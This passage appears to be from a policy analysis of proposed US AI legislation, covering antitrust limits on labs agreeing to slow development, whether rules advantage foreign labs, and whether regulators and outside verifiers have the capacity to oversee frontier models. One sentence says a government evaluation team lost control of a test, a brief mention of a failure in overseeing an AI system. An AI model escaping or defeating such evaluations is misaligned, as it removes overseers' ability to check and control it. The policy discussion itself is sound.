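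Some protection might even make the public safer, since in several race models labs race less hard when there are fewer of them. But it would also weaken competition and leave fewer cheap services, which are among the early benefits worth keeping.

### Meetings between competitors

The accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much or how fast to produce, and a good motive is a weak defense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the country's carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls under cover of a joint research program, and they settled the case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that safety justified their refusal to bid against one another on price. The Court had held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of a scheme by oil companies did not give the companies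 immunity, so the president's signature on the accord would probably not protect a private agreement to slow down.

An agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI would do the most to stop a race, but it also carries the greatest antitrust risk. Shared standards for audits or incident reports are legally safer because courts weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan.

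A law removes that risk, since a lab that obeys a federal limit isn't conspiring with anyone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees' open letter, is therefore more useful than its lack of any trigger, duty or penalty suggests. It asks the government for help with pacing that the labs could not safely arrange among themselves.

### Foreign rivals and understaffed regulators

A rule helps foreign labs only to the extent that it slows domestic ones. California's required reports add some paperwork but hardly delay a lab, so foreign rivals gain almost nothing from them. A four-month delay under the SAFE AI Act could eliminate the American lead over China if that lead is at the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate. The objection that regulation helps foreign labs is therefore strongest against the rules that do most to limit the danger.

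One reply is that Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would slow them somewhat too. Another is that a limit on speed could depend on what foreign labs do, if the government can find out quickly enough. The EU law is a partial model, because it applies to both American and Chinese developers when they sell in Europe. But neither it nor any American bill can restrain a foreign lab that operates only in its own country.

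The objection about capacity is harder to answer. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill uses a single line of its definitions to create the official who would run the system. That official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers, and would then have to oversee the verifiers and handle incident reports.

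Using outside verifiers reduces the number of experts the government has to hire, but the developer being checked would be the verifier's customer. To limit this conflict of interest, the July text would require the regulator to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether verifiers were independent. Letting the regulator assign verifiers to developers would do more to limit the conflict.

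The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not have to please a customer, but they would need to be as skilled as the people they check. AISI shows that a government can build a team able to test frontier models, but even that team lost control of a test in July. A levy of 0.1 percent of AI spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from a developer at the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, enough to pay perhaps a dozen evaluators.
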